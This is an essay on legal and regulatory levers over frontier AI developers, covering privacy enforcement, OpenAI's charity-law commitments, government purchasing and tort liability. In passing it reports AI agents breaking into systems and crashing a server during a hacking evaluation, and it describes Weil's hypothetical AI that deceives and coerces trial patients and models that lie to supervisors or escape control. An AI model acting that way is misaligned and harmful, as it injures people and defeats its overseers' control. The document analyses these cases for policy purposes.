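California's SB 53 limits the problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework, so they can't avoid liability by staying silent. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their frameworks. The Californian company in the earlier example had made no public claims about biology, which SB 53 makes unlikely if the company is a large developer. The statute therefore extends the reach of existing deception law, although it still lets the company choose vague wording.

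A consent order could reduce the incentive further. Once an enforcer has caught a company breaking its framework, it can insist that the company keep the promise for the length of the order, which for the FTC is often twenty years. The company could then no longer comply by deleting the promise from its framework. This works only on a company that has already made a specific promise and broken it, and competitors would see that the promise had led to a long legal obligation.

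### European impact assessments and bans

European privacy law imposes a duty that looks more like testing before release. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must carry out an impact assessment before processing personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, assess the risks and say how it will reduce them. If the risk would still be high, the company must consult the regulator before starting. The regulator then has up to eight weeks to give written advice, and can take six more in complex cases.

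The company writes the assessment itself, and the regulator often sees it only on request. But the regulator can ban processing before or after a product launches. No American consumer protection agency has such a direct power.

The Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, used this power against ChatGPT on March 30, 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models and did not tell them about it, that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about them, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a bug had also exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The order covered only the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to Italian users, much as Anthropic later switched off Fable 5 for everyone.

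ChatGPT came back on April 28, after OpenAI added clearer notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about users' age. These changes did not affect what the model could do. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the ban, with a paper describing how experts had tested whether it could help with chemical weapons or copy itself. The paper was available to the Garante, which did not ask for more tests of this kind.

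In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. By then, the authority's ban on ChatGPT had been over for almost three years, and OpenAI had already made the changes the authority wanted. In privacy enforcement too, a company may change its product years before a court decides whether the regulator was right.

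Ireland's Data Protection Commission matters more for most large companies, because their European headquarters are there. Google planned to launch its Bard chatbot in the European Union in June 2023. The Irish regulator said it had not received a detailed briefing or seen an impact assessment, and Google postponed the launch. Google launched Bard on July 13, after giving users more information and more control over their data. It also promised to give the regulator a report three months after the launch.

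Meta waited longer. In June 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, it paused a plan to train its models on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram. It then put off launching its Meta AI assistant in Europe, saying that without this data it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product. Meta released a limited version in March 2025 and, after improving its notices and objection form, began training on European posts that May.

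A regulator kept one model off the European market for about a month and helped delay another by about nine months, both without a court judgment. Privacy enforcement would be one of the strongest levers available if delay were all that mattered.

### Why the hazard was still personal data

Privacy regulators can act only when personal data is processed, and they can consider only the risks that arise from that processing. Under the GDPR, those risks can include physical harm. But a model learns to help with a pathogen mainly from scientific papers, and it would be just as dangerous if the company deleted every name from its training data. Deaths in a resulting epidemic would therefore not result from the company's use of the victims' data.

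The Irish and Italian regulators also employ people who know about consent, security and children's data, but few who could judge a model's answers about virology. The case for stretching their powers is weaker than it was in 2023, when one might have argued that nobody else in Europe could act. The EU AI Act has since given the European Commission the job of supervising tests for systemic risk.

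A ban in one country is also a poor way to prevent a catastrophe. When OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, Italians' data gained some protection even though the chatbot stayed available elsewhere. But if Italy banned a model that helps with pathogens, an attacker in another country could still use it, and the resulting epidemic could reach Italy. An EU-wide ban has the same weakness, unless losing the European market persuades the company to change the model everywhere.

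The European Data Protection Board nevertheless advised in December 2024 that data-protection authorities can order a company to erase a model it developed with unlawfully processed data. Erasure would be a severe penalty, but as with the FTC's deletion orders, the company could train an equally capable replacement on lawful data.

Privacy law has a better chance against models that escape. An agent that breaks into a hospital's records handles personal data, whatever its developer intended. An OpenAI agent allegedly got into a health database in Australia. If this happened in Europe, a regulator could investigate whether the developer had taken proper security measures. The developer might reply that it never decided to process those records and so wasn't responsible for them under the GDPR. If that defence failed, the regulator could order the developer to stop running such agents until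 it had contained them. The order would not stop the developer from releasing a model that could explain how to grow a pathogen.

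## Conditions set through charity law and government purchasing

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model that helps with a pathogen, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware made this power a condition of letting the company restructure in October 2025. Because they were bargaining over a charity's purpose, they didn't have to show that a consumer had been deceived or that personal data had been misused. A government agency that buys a model has similar freedom, because a contract can cover any hazard the parties choose.

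### Why two attorneys general had a say

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. If the directors of an ordinary company misuse its money, its shareholders can sue them. A charity has no shareholders, and its beneficiaries are usually too numerous to organise a lawsuit, so the attorney general is responsible for taking action instead. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity".

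California Attorney General Bonta relied on a state law about supervising charities. According to his agreement with OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025), the law also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

In 2024 OpenAI planned to free its for-profit business from its nonprofit's oversight. Jennings opened a review that October and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. After she and Bonta pressed the company, it proposed instead to keep the nonprofit in control and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied to him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained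 "serious misconceptions".

Jennings and Bonta had leverage because they could obstruct the restructuring OpenAI wanted. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told KPBS (2025) that nonprofit status had made it hard for the company to raise capital and give employees shares. The two officials could have gone to court to oppose the restructuring, and even a lawsuit they eventually lost might have delayed it for years.

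### What OpenAI agreed to

The California agreement and Jennings's statement contain nearly the same safety terms:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area.
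- It can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.
- Its chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend the company's board meetings and receives the safety information that its directors get.

The duty to consider only the mission is unusually strict. If postponing a model would cost OpenAI a billion dollars in sales, the directors must disregard that loss. They could still release the model on the ground that a less careful rival would otherwise get ahead, which would be bad for humanity. Because the duty restricts only the reasons for a decision, a director who wants to release a model can usually find a reason that it allows.

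The agreement also doesn't require any particular test or define what level of danger is unacceptable. The committee's powers predate the agreement, which traces them to a September 2024 board resolution and describes the approval right as consistent with existing practice. The attorneys general mainly made those powers harder to remove, since OpenAI must now notify both states before materially changing the committee's authority.

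Bonta's office also gets continuing access to information. Senior people from the company must be available to meet his staff every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, a change of mission, or the loss of its right to appoint directors. He can hire experts to review these changes at the nonprofit's expense.

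But OpenAI does not have to give Bonta such notice of a new model. The company could finish training a model that helps with pathogens, argue about it internally and release it between two quarterly meetings. Even if he found out in time, he could not order a halt himself. He would have to persuade the committee, or convince a San Francisco judge that OpenAI was breaking the agreement.

### Whether anyone has used these powers

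The committee has delayed models. In May 2026, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman that it had "formally requested a delay" twice. He said its requests for more data had also delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony appears in a compliance review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring.

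This is the best evidence that conditions on a charity can hold back a frontier model. It also answers Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) when the deal was announced that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. However, the public doesn't know when the delays happened, how long they lasted or what the committee was worried about. Some may have come before the attorneys general signed anything.

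The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 was a harder test. On June 27, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its agents to a hacking evaluation, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. The company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. Not For Private Gain points out that these were all decisions about safety and security, the one area where the restructuring left the mission as the only consideration. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of them. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

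The committee may well have heard nothing. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that it has its own staff. If it gets its information from the company, it will usually learn what the company thinks important. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body that has the power to stop the company's products.

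Critics also object that the two boards overlap. Until September 2026, Kolter was the nonprofit's only director who didn't also sit on the company's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then became the second, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy scorecard, calls this the bare minimum, because nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards.

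The overlap probably matters for safety in practice, even though the company's directors must also put the mission first on safety questions. Before Christiano joined, six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. Several run companies that are OpenAI customers. A director whose firm is waiting for the next model may find it harder to believe that the model is dangerous.

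The attorneys general have mostly asked questions so far. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial. He has grounds to do so if OpenAI misled him, since he promised not to object on the condition that the company had given him accurate and complete information.

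Bonta opened a formal investigation after the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Delaware also served one (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Bonta sued in November under consumer and nuisance law, which lets him seek penalties and an order about how OpenAI runs its tests, whereas the restructuring agreement mostly covers who sits on which board and what those members may consider.

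### Why charity law does not reach other developers

Google and Meta have never been charities, so no attorney general supervises their purposes. Like the new OpenAI, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to make such a corporation's directors weigh its public purpose, and those shareholders may have the most to lose from a delay.

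The nearest equivalent for an ordinary company is charter revocation, which Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to order when a corporation abuses its powers. Dissolving a company is so drastic that it's hard to imagine a judge doing it to a leading technology company for failing to test a model for biological risks.

Bartlett described both OpenAI's nonprofit origin and its new structure as unusual. They may become more so, because a founder who has watched OpenAI spend a year negotiating with two states has a good reason to start an ordinary company instead. Charity law therefore applies only to developers that promised at the outset to serve the public.

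Even with OpenAI, the attorneys general had the most leverage while the company needed them. They may have leverage again when OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm that the nonprofit's rights will survive the sale. If the sale would weaken those rights, OpenAI will have to notify Bonta first.

### Safety terms in federal contracts

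A government agency can ask to see test results before it buys a model, reserve the right to run its own tests, and refuse to pay if the model fails. If a supplier falsely certifies that it ran a test, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses, a remedy most customers lack. An employee who knows about the lie can start the lawsuit and keep part of the money, and an engineer at an AI company would be well placed to do this.

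A clause in a government contract may not cover the models that everyone else uses, because developers can build separate versions for government customers. LawAI's hypothetical clause against publishing unreviewed models would close this gap, but it would also be easier to challenge in court.

President Biden set a comparable condition in 2021, when he required federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against Covid-19. Three federal appeals courts held that this probably exceeded his authority, which comes from a statute about buying goods and services efficiently. A developer could similarly argue that testing a model the government isn't buying has little to do with efficient purchasing. A requirement to test the product being sold is much safer legally.

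In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency that wants a model to decide disability claims has to check that the model decides them properly, but not whether it can help someone grow a pathogen, because the agency won't use it for that.

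Other terms concern what a model says or what the buyer may do with it. A presidential order of July 2025 requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and free of ideological bias. Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction governs what the Pentagon may do with a model. None of these terms requires a developer to test whether a model could help with weapons or lead to a loss of control. An agency could add such a test to its next contract without asking Congress, so the tests are missing more because of officials' priorities than because of legal limits.

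### The designation of Anthropic

Anthropic kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance despite Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered the government to end its contracts with the company. OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Both let officials exclude a supplier from certain government purchases if its products might be open to sabotage or tampering. Congress mainly had in mind suppliers that a hostile foreign government could influence, but Anthropic is American, and the dispute began over the terms on which it would sell.

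Anthropic challenged the two designations separately. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other, 2–1. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

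The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about who should decide how it uses AI. A commander can't plan an operation around a supplier's terms of service, and voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Someone who accepts this could still think the Pentagon should have just bought from a company with fewer conditions, as it did the same day. The designation went further than a refusal to buy, and every other supplier could see what happened to the company that kept its limits.

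The majority's reasoning could also reduce safety. Any developer that runs a model on its own servers can change how the model behaves. Anthropic used this ability in June, when it switched off Fable 5 and later added a stronger safeguard. If the government treats this ability as a threat, it will see the safest supplier as one that hands over a model and can never change it again. Nobody could then repair that copy from outside if it turned out to be dangerous.

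Anthropic's limits were not tests, and only the one on autonomous weapons has much to do with catastrophic risk. Still, the case is the most forceful use of federal purchasing power against an AI developer so far, and officials used it to remove a restriction.

### Declining the contract, or changing the official

A developer that doesn't want to test its models can decline to sell to the government. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, which is not much for companies with billions in revenue. Anthropic gave up its contract over two restrictions it cared about. A less careful developer could do the same over a test that threatened to delay its main product by six months. A contract term requiring tests would therefore work best on companies that want the government's business and would mostly run the tests anyway.

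Exclusion is a stronger threat than the loss of one contract, because it can also make other contractors wary of using the company's models. An official could try to use that threat to get more testing. If a developer's control over its model is a supply-chain risk, a model that nobody has checked for hidden flaws seems at least as good an example of one. But exclusion would only keep the model out of government work, so members of the public, including terrorists, could still use it.

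OpenAI also consented to its conditions, but it can't withdraw in the same way. It needed the attorneys general to let its restructuring go ahead, and they have now done so. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and it applies to every model the company develops, whoever the customer is.

Government purchasing and charity law also fail differently when an official wants fewer safeguards. Within two months of Hegseth's instruction, the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for limits the Pentagon had once accepted. An attorney general who didn't care about AI safety could skip the quarterly meetings and never go to court. A California attorney general friendly to OpenAI could agree with the company to end California's agreement, though the commitments to Delaware would remain. But neither attorney general could order the committee to approve a model it thought dangerous.

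That makes charity law the more durable of the two, although it still needs an interested official if the committee fails. Both states elect their attorneys general, and companies have noticed. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) describes how a new political group linked to the AI industry paid for an advertising campaign during this year's Democratic primary for the office.

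Charity law and government purchasing may already overlap in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. If "safety and security" includes how the military uses a model, the committee had a right to review the deal and the directors had to ignore its financial value. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI whether the committee reviewed it. OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security."

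## Whether liability can deter a catastrophe no company could pay for

A person injured by a model can sue its developer without waiting for an attorney general to act, and the developer can't avoid the suit by turning down a contract. A company that expects such suits has a reason to look for dangers before it releases a model. The strength of that reason depends on what the injured person has to prove and how much the company has to lose.

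### What an injured person has to prove

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Gabriel Weil explains how narrow this test is in a podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024). When a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether he was speeding or texting, not whether his trip was worth the risk or whether he could have made it in a smaller car. Weil expects courts to treat developers the same way. They might ask why a company skipped a safety measure that its rivals take, but not whether it should have built the model at all. Negligence law can therefore encourage tests that are already standard, but it does almost nothing to limit how capable models become.

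Product liability applies to things a business sells, so it does not cover a model a company uses only internally. A product can have three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own specifications, such as a copy of a model with the wrong weights. A warning defect is a failure to tell buyers about a danger. For a design defect, the plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. Weil thinks design claims will work much like negligence claims, because both are hard to win when nobody knows how to build a safe system.

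Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a company pays even if it was careful. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour who sets off dynamite and one who keeps a tiger. The activity must be uncommon and must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A developer would say that AI isn't uncommon, because so many people use it every day. Weil could answer that the activity is training frontier models, which only a handful of companies do. He thinks courts could accept this without departing far from existing law, but he doesn't expect them to unless they come to see AI as much more dangerous than they do now.

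The change would matter because a developer that must pay for harm even if it was careful has to consider whether to build or release the model, as well as which tests to run. Strict liability is the only one of these doctrines that could push a company towards a less capable model.

### The suits so far

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that the company's chatbot had drawn him into a harmful relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward, including product liability claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

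The two sides announced a settlement in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Duffy reported for CNN that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available. Google was a defendant because it had paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. Plaintiffs can look for a defendant able to pay by suing a small company's rich partner as well.

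Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. Besides damages, they asked for age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Of these, the audits would come closest to a testing duty, but they would cover only one hazard.

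More suits followed, including one that a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in March 2026 over a severe psychiatric illness (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). The same month, the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three negligence suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix counted five private complaints against OpenAI in the same week that eight states sued it.

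| Suit | Harm alleged | Status | Safety change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms | Company had already barred under-18s from open-ended chats |
| Raine v. OpenAI | Suicide of a 16-year-old | No reported verdict or settlement | OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the suit |
| Pennsylvania user v. OpenAI and Microsoft | Severe psychiatric illness | No reported outcome | None known |
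| Epilepsy suit against OpenAI | Death after reducing medication | Filed October 2026 | None known |
| Three Tech Justice Law suits against OpenAI | A 15-year-old's death, and mental health harms | Filed October 2026 | None known |

None of these changes is known to have come from a court order or a settlement. eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits* reports that Character.AI banned open-ended chats for minors before the settlements. The suits probably contributed to the ban, but parents, regulators and senators were also pressing the company. OpenAI introduced parental controls so soon after the Raine suit that the two are hard to see as unrelated.

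These cases are fairly good evidence that pending lawsuits change products, but poor evidence about catastrophic risk. The changes restrict who can talk to a chatbot and about what, and a company could make all of them without finding out whether its model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

### More harm than a company can pay for

A developer is about to release a model that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the loss, or $1 billion. But the developer could pay at most $10 billion, even if it sold everything it owned and collected on every insurance policy. Its expected payment is therefore only $1 million, a thousandth of the expected harm.

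Suppose that waiting six months for better safety tools would halve the risk and cost the developer $100 million in sales. The delay would save the public $500 million in expected harm but save the developer only $500,000. A company that cared only about its own costs would release the model now.

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when it can't pay the damages a court orders. Strict liability does not solve this problem, because the developer would be liable for the whole $10 trillion but still couldn't pay it. If the catastrophe killed everyone, there would also be no one to bring a lawsuit.

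A commenter on Weil's summary of his work, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, objected that a disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks could bankrupt Meta or Google, and that this prospect should be deterrent enough. It surely deters executives to some extent. But if a $10 billion loss would bankrupt a company, the company has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion loss than a $10 billion one. A 1-in-10,000 chance of bankruptcy is also small compared with ordinary business risks, such as falling a year behind a competitor.

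The problem is less severe for the richest developers. Google's parent company is worth trillions of dollars and could pay far more than the firm in the example. But much of that value is its share price, which would collapse after a catastrophe, when the victims needed the money. A large company might also put a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets, though courts sometimes make the parent pay anyway.

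### A charge for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay punitive damages when something smaller than a catastrophe goes wrong. These damages are added to compensation for the actual injury, and courts now use them mainly to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would use them to charge a developer for the uninsurable risk it took, even though the catastrophe never happened.

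Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. Unable to recruit enough people honestly, it deceives and coerces some of them, and a few hundred fall ill. They could recover damages for their injuries through an ordinary lawsuit. But the developer presumably believed that the system would behave, and it can't have been certain that a system that would deceive patients would do nothing worse. Weil would have the jury estimate how large a risk of catastrophe a reasonable developer should have seen when it released the system, and add damages for that risk to the award.

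The damages needed depend on how likely a near miss is. In the example, the developer's expected payment falls short of the expected harm by $999 million. If the release has a 50% chance of causing a near miss for which victims can sue, damages of about $2 billion would add about $1 billion to the expected payment and close the gap. The developer could pay that. It would also have a reason to wait six months, because halving the risk would halve the award and save it about $500 million in expected damages.

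If the chance of a near miss is only 1%, the award would have to be about $100 billion, ten times what the developer can pay. A court could collect at most $10 billion, which adds $100 million to the developer's expected costs and leaves about nine-tenths of the gap. For a company of this size, the proposal works in full only if the chance of a near miss is at least about 10%. A company that could pay $100 billion could just about cover the award in the 1% case.

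Loss of control is probably closer to the 50% case, since minor escapes are likely to come first. A model that helps with a pathogen is closer to the 1% case or worse.

Weil also wants the award to depend on whether the precautions that would have prevented the near miss would reduce the larger risk. If a model gives a patient the wrong dose because of a faulty drug database, correcting the database does little to prevent an AI takeover, so the developer should pay only ordinary damages. If the model lied to its supervisors, preventing the lies might prevent much worse harm, so the award should be high.

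### The constitutional limit on punitive damages

If the near miss in the 50% case caused $10 million in actual injuries, the $2 billion award would be 200 times the compensation, and an American court would probably reduce it.

The Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive damages violate the constitutional right to due process. In 1996 it threw out a $2 million punitive award against BMW, which had sold a doctor a repainted car as new. The award was 500 times his $4,000 loss. In 2003 it rejected a punitive award against the insurer State Farm that was 145 times the compensatory damages, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. It added that higher ratios might be allowed where particularly bad conduct had caused only a small loss.

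A punitive award of nine times the compensation would be $90 million in the example. With a 50% chance of a near miss, that adds $45 million to the developer's expected costs, less than a twentieth of what the calculation requires.

The Court has upheld a much larger ratio. In 1993 it let stand a $10 million award on actual damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions if it had worked. Potential harm can therefore count. But in 2007, in a smoker's case against Philip Morris, the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the suit, and explained that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. This is a more serious obstacle to Weil's proposal than the ratio, because nearly all of the $10 trillion in harm would fall on people outside the suit. A patient in the drug trial could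 at most claim that the system might have killed him too.

State law is another obstacle, because it generally allows juries to award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil calls recklessness a step above negligence, which is itself hard to prove. Developers' own warnings might help prove recklessness. A company that tells the public its technology could kill millions can't easily claim later that it was unaware of the danger, though it could still claim that it took every precaution it knew of.

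Weil thinks courts are unlikely to change these rules. A state legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, and he suggests that a statute might also ease the constitutional problem by giving companies fair notice. He notes that a court can't announce a rule until a case reaches it, which may be too late if AI improves very quickly. Although his proposal starts from an old body of law, it would therefore work best as legislation. Courts could adopt parts of it, especially strict liability, but existing law gives the least support to the part that addresses uninsurable risk.

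### Whether there will be near misses

Weil accepts that his scheme under-deters any catastrophe that gives no warning. He told Filan that if people can be confident near misses are unlikely, "you're going to want other policy tools". He also argues that the near misses don't have to happen, as long as developers expect them. A company that feared a $2 billion award might take enough care to avoid one.

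A developer might instead avoid the award without becoming safer, by training its models not to do the small, visible things that lead to lawsuits while leaving the larger danger alone. Weil raises this problem himself, which is why he wants the award tied to precautions that reduce both risks. That helps if a jury can identify those precautions, but researchers often can't.

A developer could also hide the near miss. If reporting an accident may cost $2 billion, the developer's lawyers will want as few people as possible to know about it. Accidents inside the company are much easier to hide than public ones, such as this year's break-ins by AI agents, because victims notice those. Laws that require incident reports, such as SB 53, would make Weil's proposal work better.

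Jurors could not reliably estimate the risk, and estimates from the two sides' experts might differ by a factor of a thousand. Weil replies that juries already put figures on pain and suffering, and that individual errors don't matter much if juries aren't biased. This is right for companies that face many suits, because the juries' errors would average out. But a developer that expects one huge award in its lifetime has to guess what a single jury will do. The uncertainty could make it more cautious than necessary, or persuade it that the threat isn't real.

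Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), though he doesn't oppose regulation that leaves people free to sue. He argues that under liability the government doesn't need to know which precautions work, because that question is left to the companies, which have most of the expertise. This is an advantage over a fixed list of tests, but it only helps if a company has enough money for the threat of damages to matter to it.

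### Proving what caused the harm

Causation is disputed even in the chatbot cases. The Raines have a record of Adam's conversations with ChatGPT, but OpenAI responded that he had misused the chatbot, that it had told him to seek help more than 100 times, and that it did not cause his death.

After an epidemic, investigators might not know who made the pathogen or which model helped. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer would have no record of what he asked. If investigators did find a record, the developer could argue that the attacker would have got the same answer from another company's model. A court might reject that argument, because the model he used did help him. But it would still have to decide how much the help mattered to someone who perhaps already had a biology degree and a laboratory.

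The developer would also blame the criminal. Courts sometimes hold a company responsible for a stranger's crime if the crime was foreseeable, and here the company's own test results might be the best evidence that it was. This gives developers an incentive not to test, because one that finds a danger and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself. However, courts have held since the asbestos cases that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to test.

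Several companies may share the blame, for instance if one trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. In many states an injured person can collect the whole judgment from any one of them, which can then seek contributions from the rest. In others each company pays only its own share. Collecting from the whole chain of companies raises the amount available, but Weil expects the increase to be less than tenfold, while the shortfall in the worked example is a thousandfold.

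### Insurers

Insurance can reduce the judgment-proof problem by increasing the amount a company can pay. Insurers can also require tests. In the nineteenth century, American insurers inspected steam boilers before covering them, and owners had to fix any faults the inspectors found to get a policy. An insurer with billions at stake could likewise require a developer to test a frontier model and fix any problems before covering it.

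But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to work out which kinds were dangerous. No one has comparable figures for AI catastrophes. Weil told Filan in 2024 that he understood the largest liability policies to cover around $10 billion. If a court valued each death at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, such a policy would cover about a thousand deaths. According to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

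Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Older policies often covered AI losses only because they didn't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent AI", and the law firm Fenwick expects it to fade (*The End of ‘Silent AI’?*). Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. By July, insurers were preparing to use exclusions more widely (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*).

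The wording of an exclusion may matter a great deal, since a broad one could remove cover for any loss with some connection to AI. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the scope of the new exclusions. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

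These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, such as a law firm with a chatbot on its website. A business without cover may demand that the developer provide evidence of testing or promise to pay for any damage. That gives developers another reason to test, but mainly for the errors that worry these customers.

If an insurer refuses to cover a frontier developer, the developer can still legally release its model uninsured, leaving victims with less to collect. The refusal would block the release only if a law made insurance compulsory. Weil proposes such a law, which would require more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities, and he was still arguing for it at a talk in February, according to Harvard College (2026). An insurer would then decide whether the model was safe enough to release. Few insurers could write a $100 billion policy, so requiring one might work as a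 ban, at least until several insurers learned to share the risk.

### Stopping a release in advance

A court order that stopped a dangerous release would avoid the judgment-proof problem. Executives' warnings have led people to ask whether anyone could get such an order before a disaster, and the lawyers consulted for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were doubtful.

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A future injury must be imminent, which the Supreme Court has described as "certainly impending", though it sometimes accepts a substantial risk. The Court is also reluctant to count an injury that depends on guesses about what an independent person will do. A leaked report that a model helps with pathogens would be much better evidence than a general fear of AI, but the harm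 would still depend on what an unidentified criminal does.

In 2025, Tamlyn Hunt, representing himself, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted certain safety measures. His Scientific American article, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, lists governance reforms, safeguards against the manipulation of democratic processes, and protection for Hawaii's cultural and natural resources among the measures. OpenAI replied that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025).

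The judge dismissed the complaint that September in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2025). Hunt had argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake, but the judge found that he had no standing, according to Midpage's summary, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*. She let him amend most of his claims, and in October he requested an immediate ban. OpenAI replied that shutting its service in one state would not prevent the harms he feared, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). That is plainly true of an epidemic, at least. There is no report that the court granted the ban.

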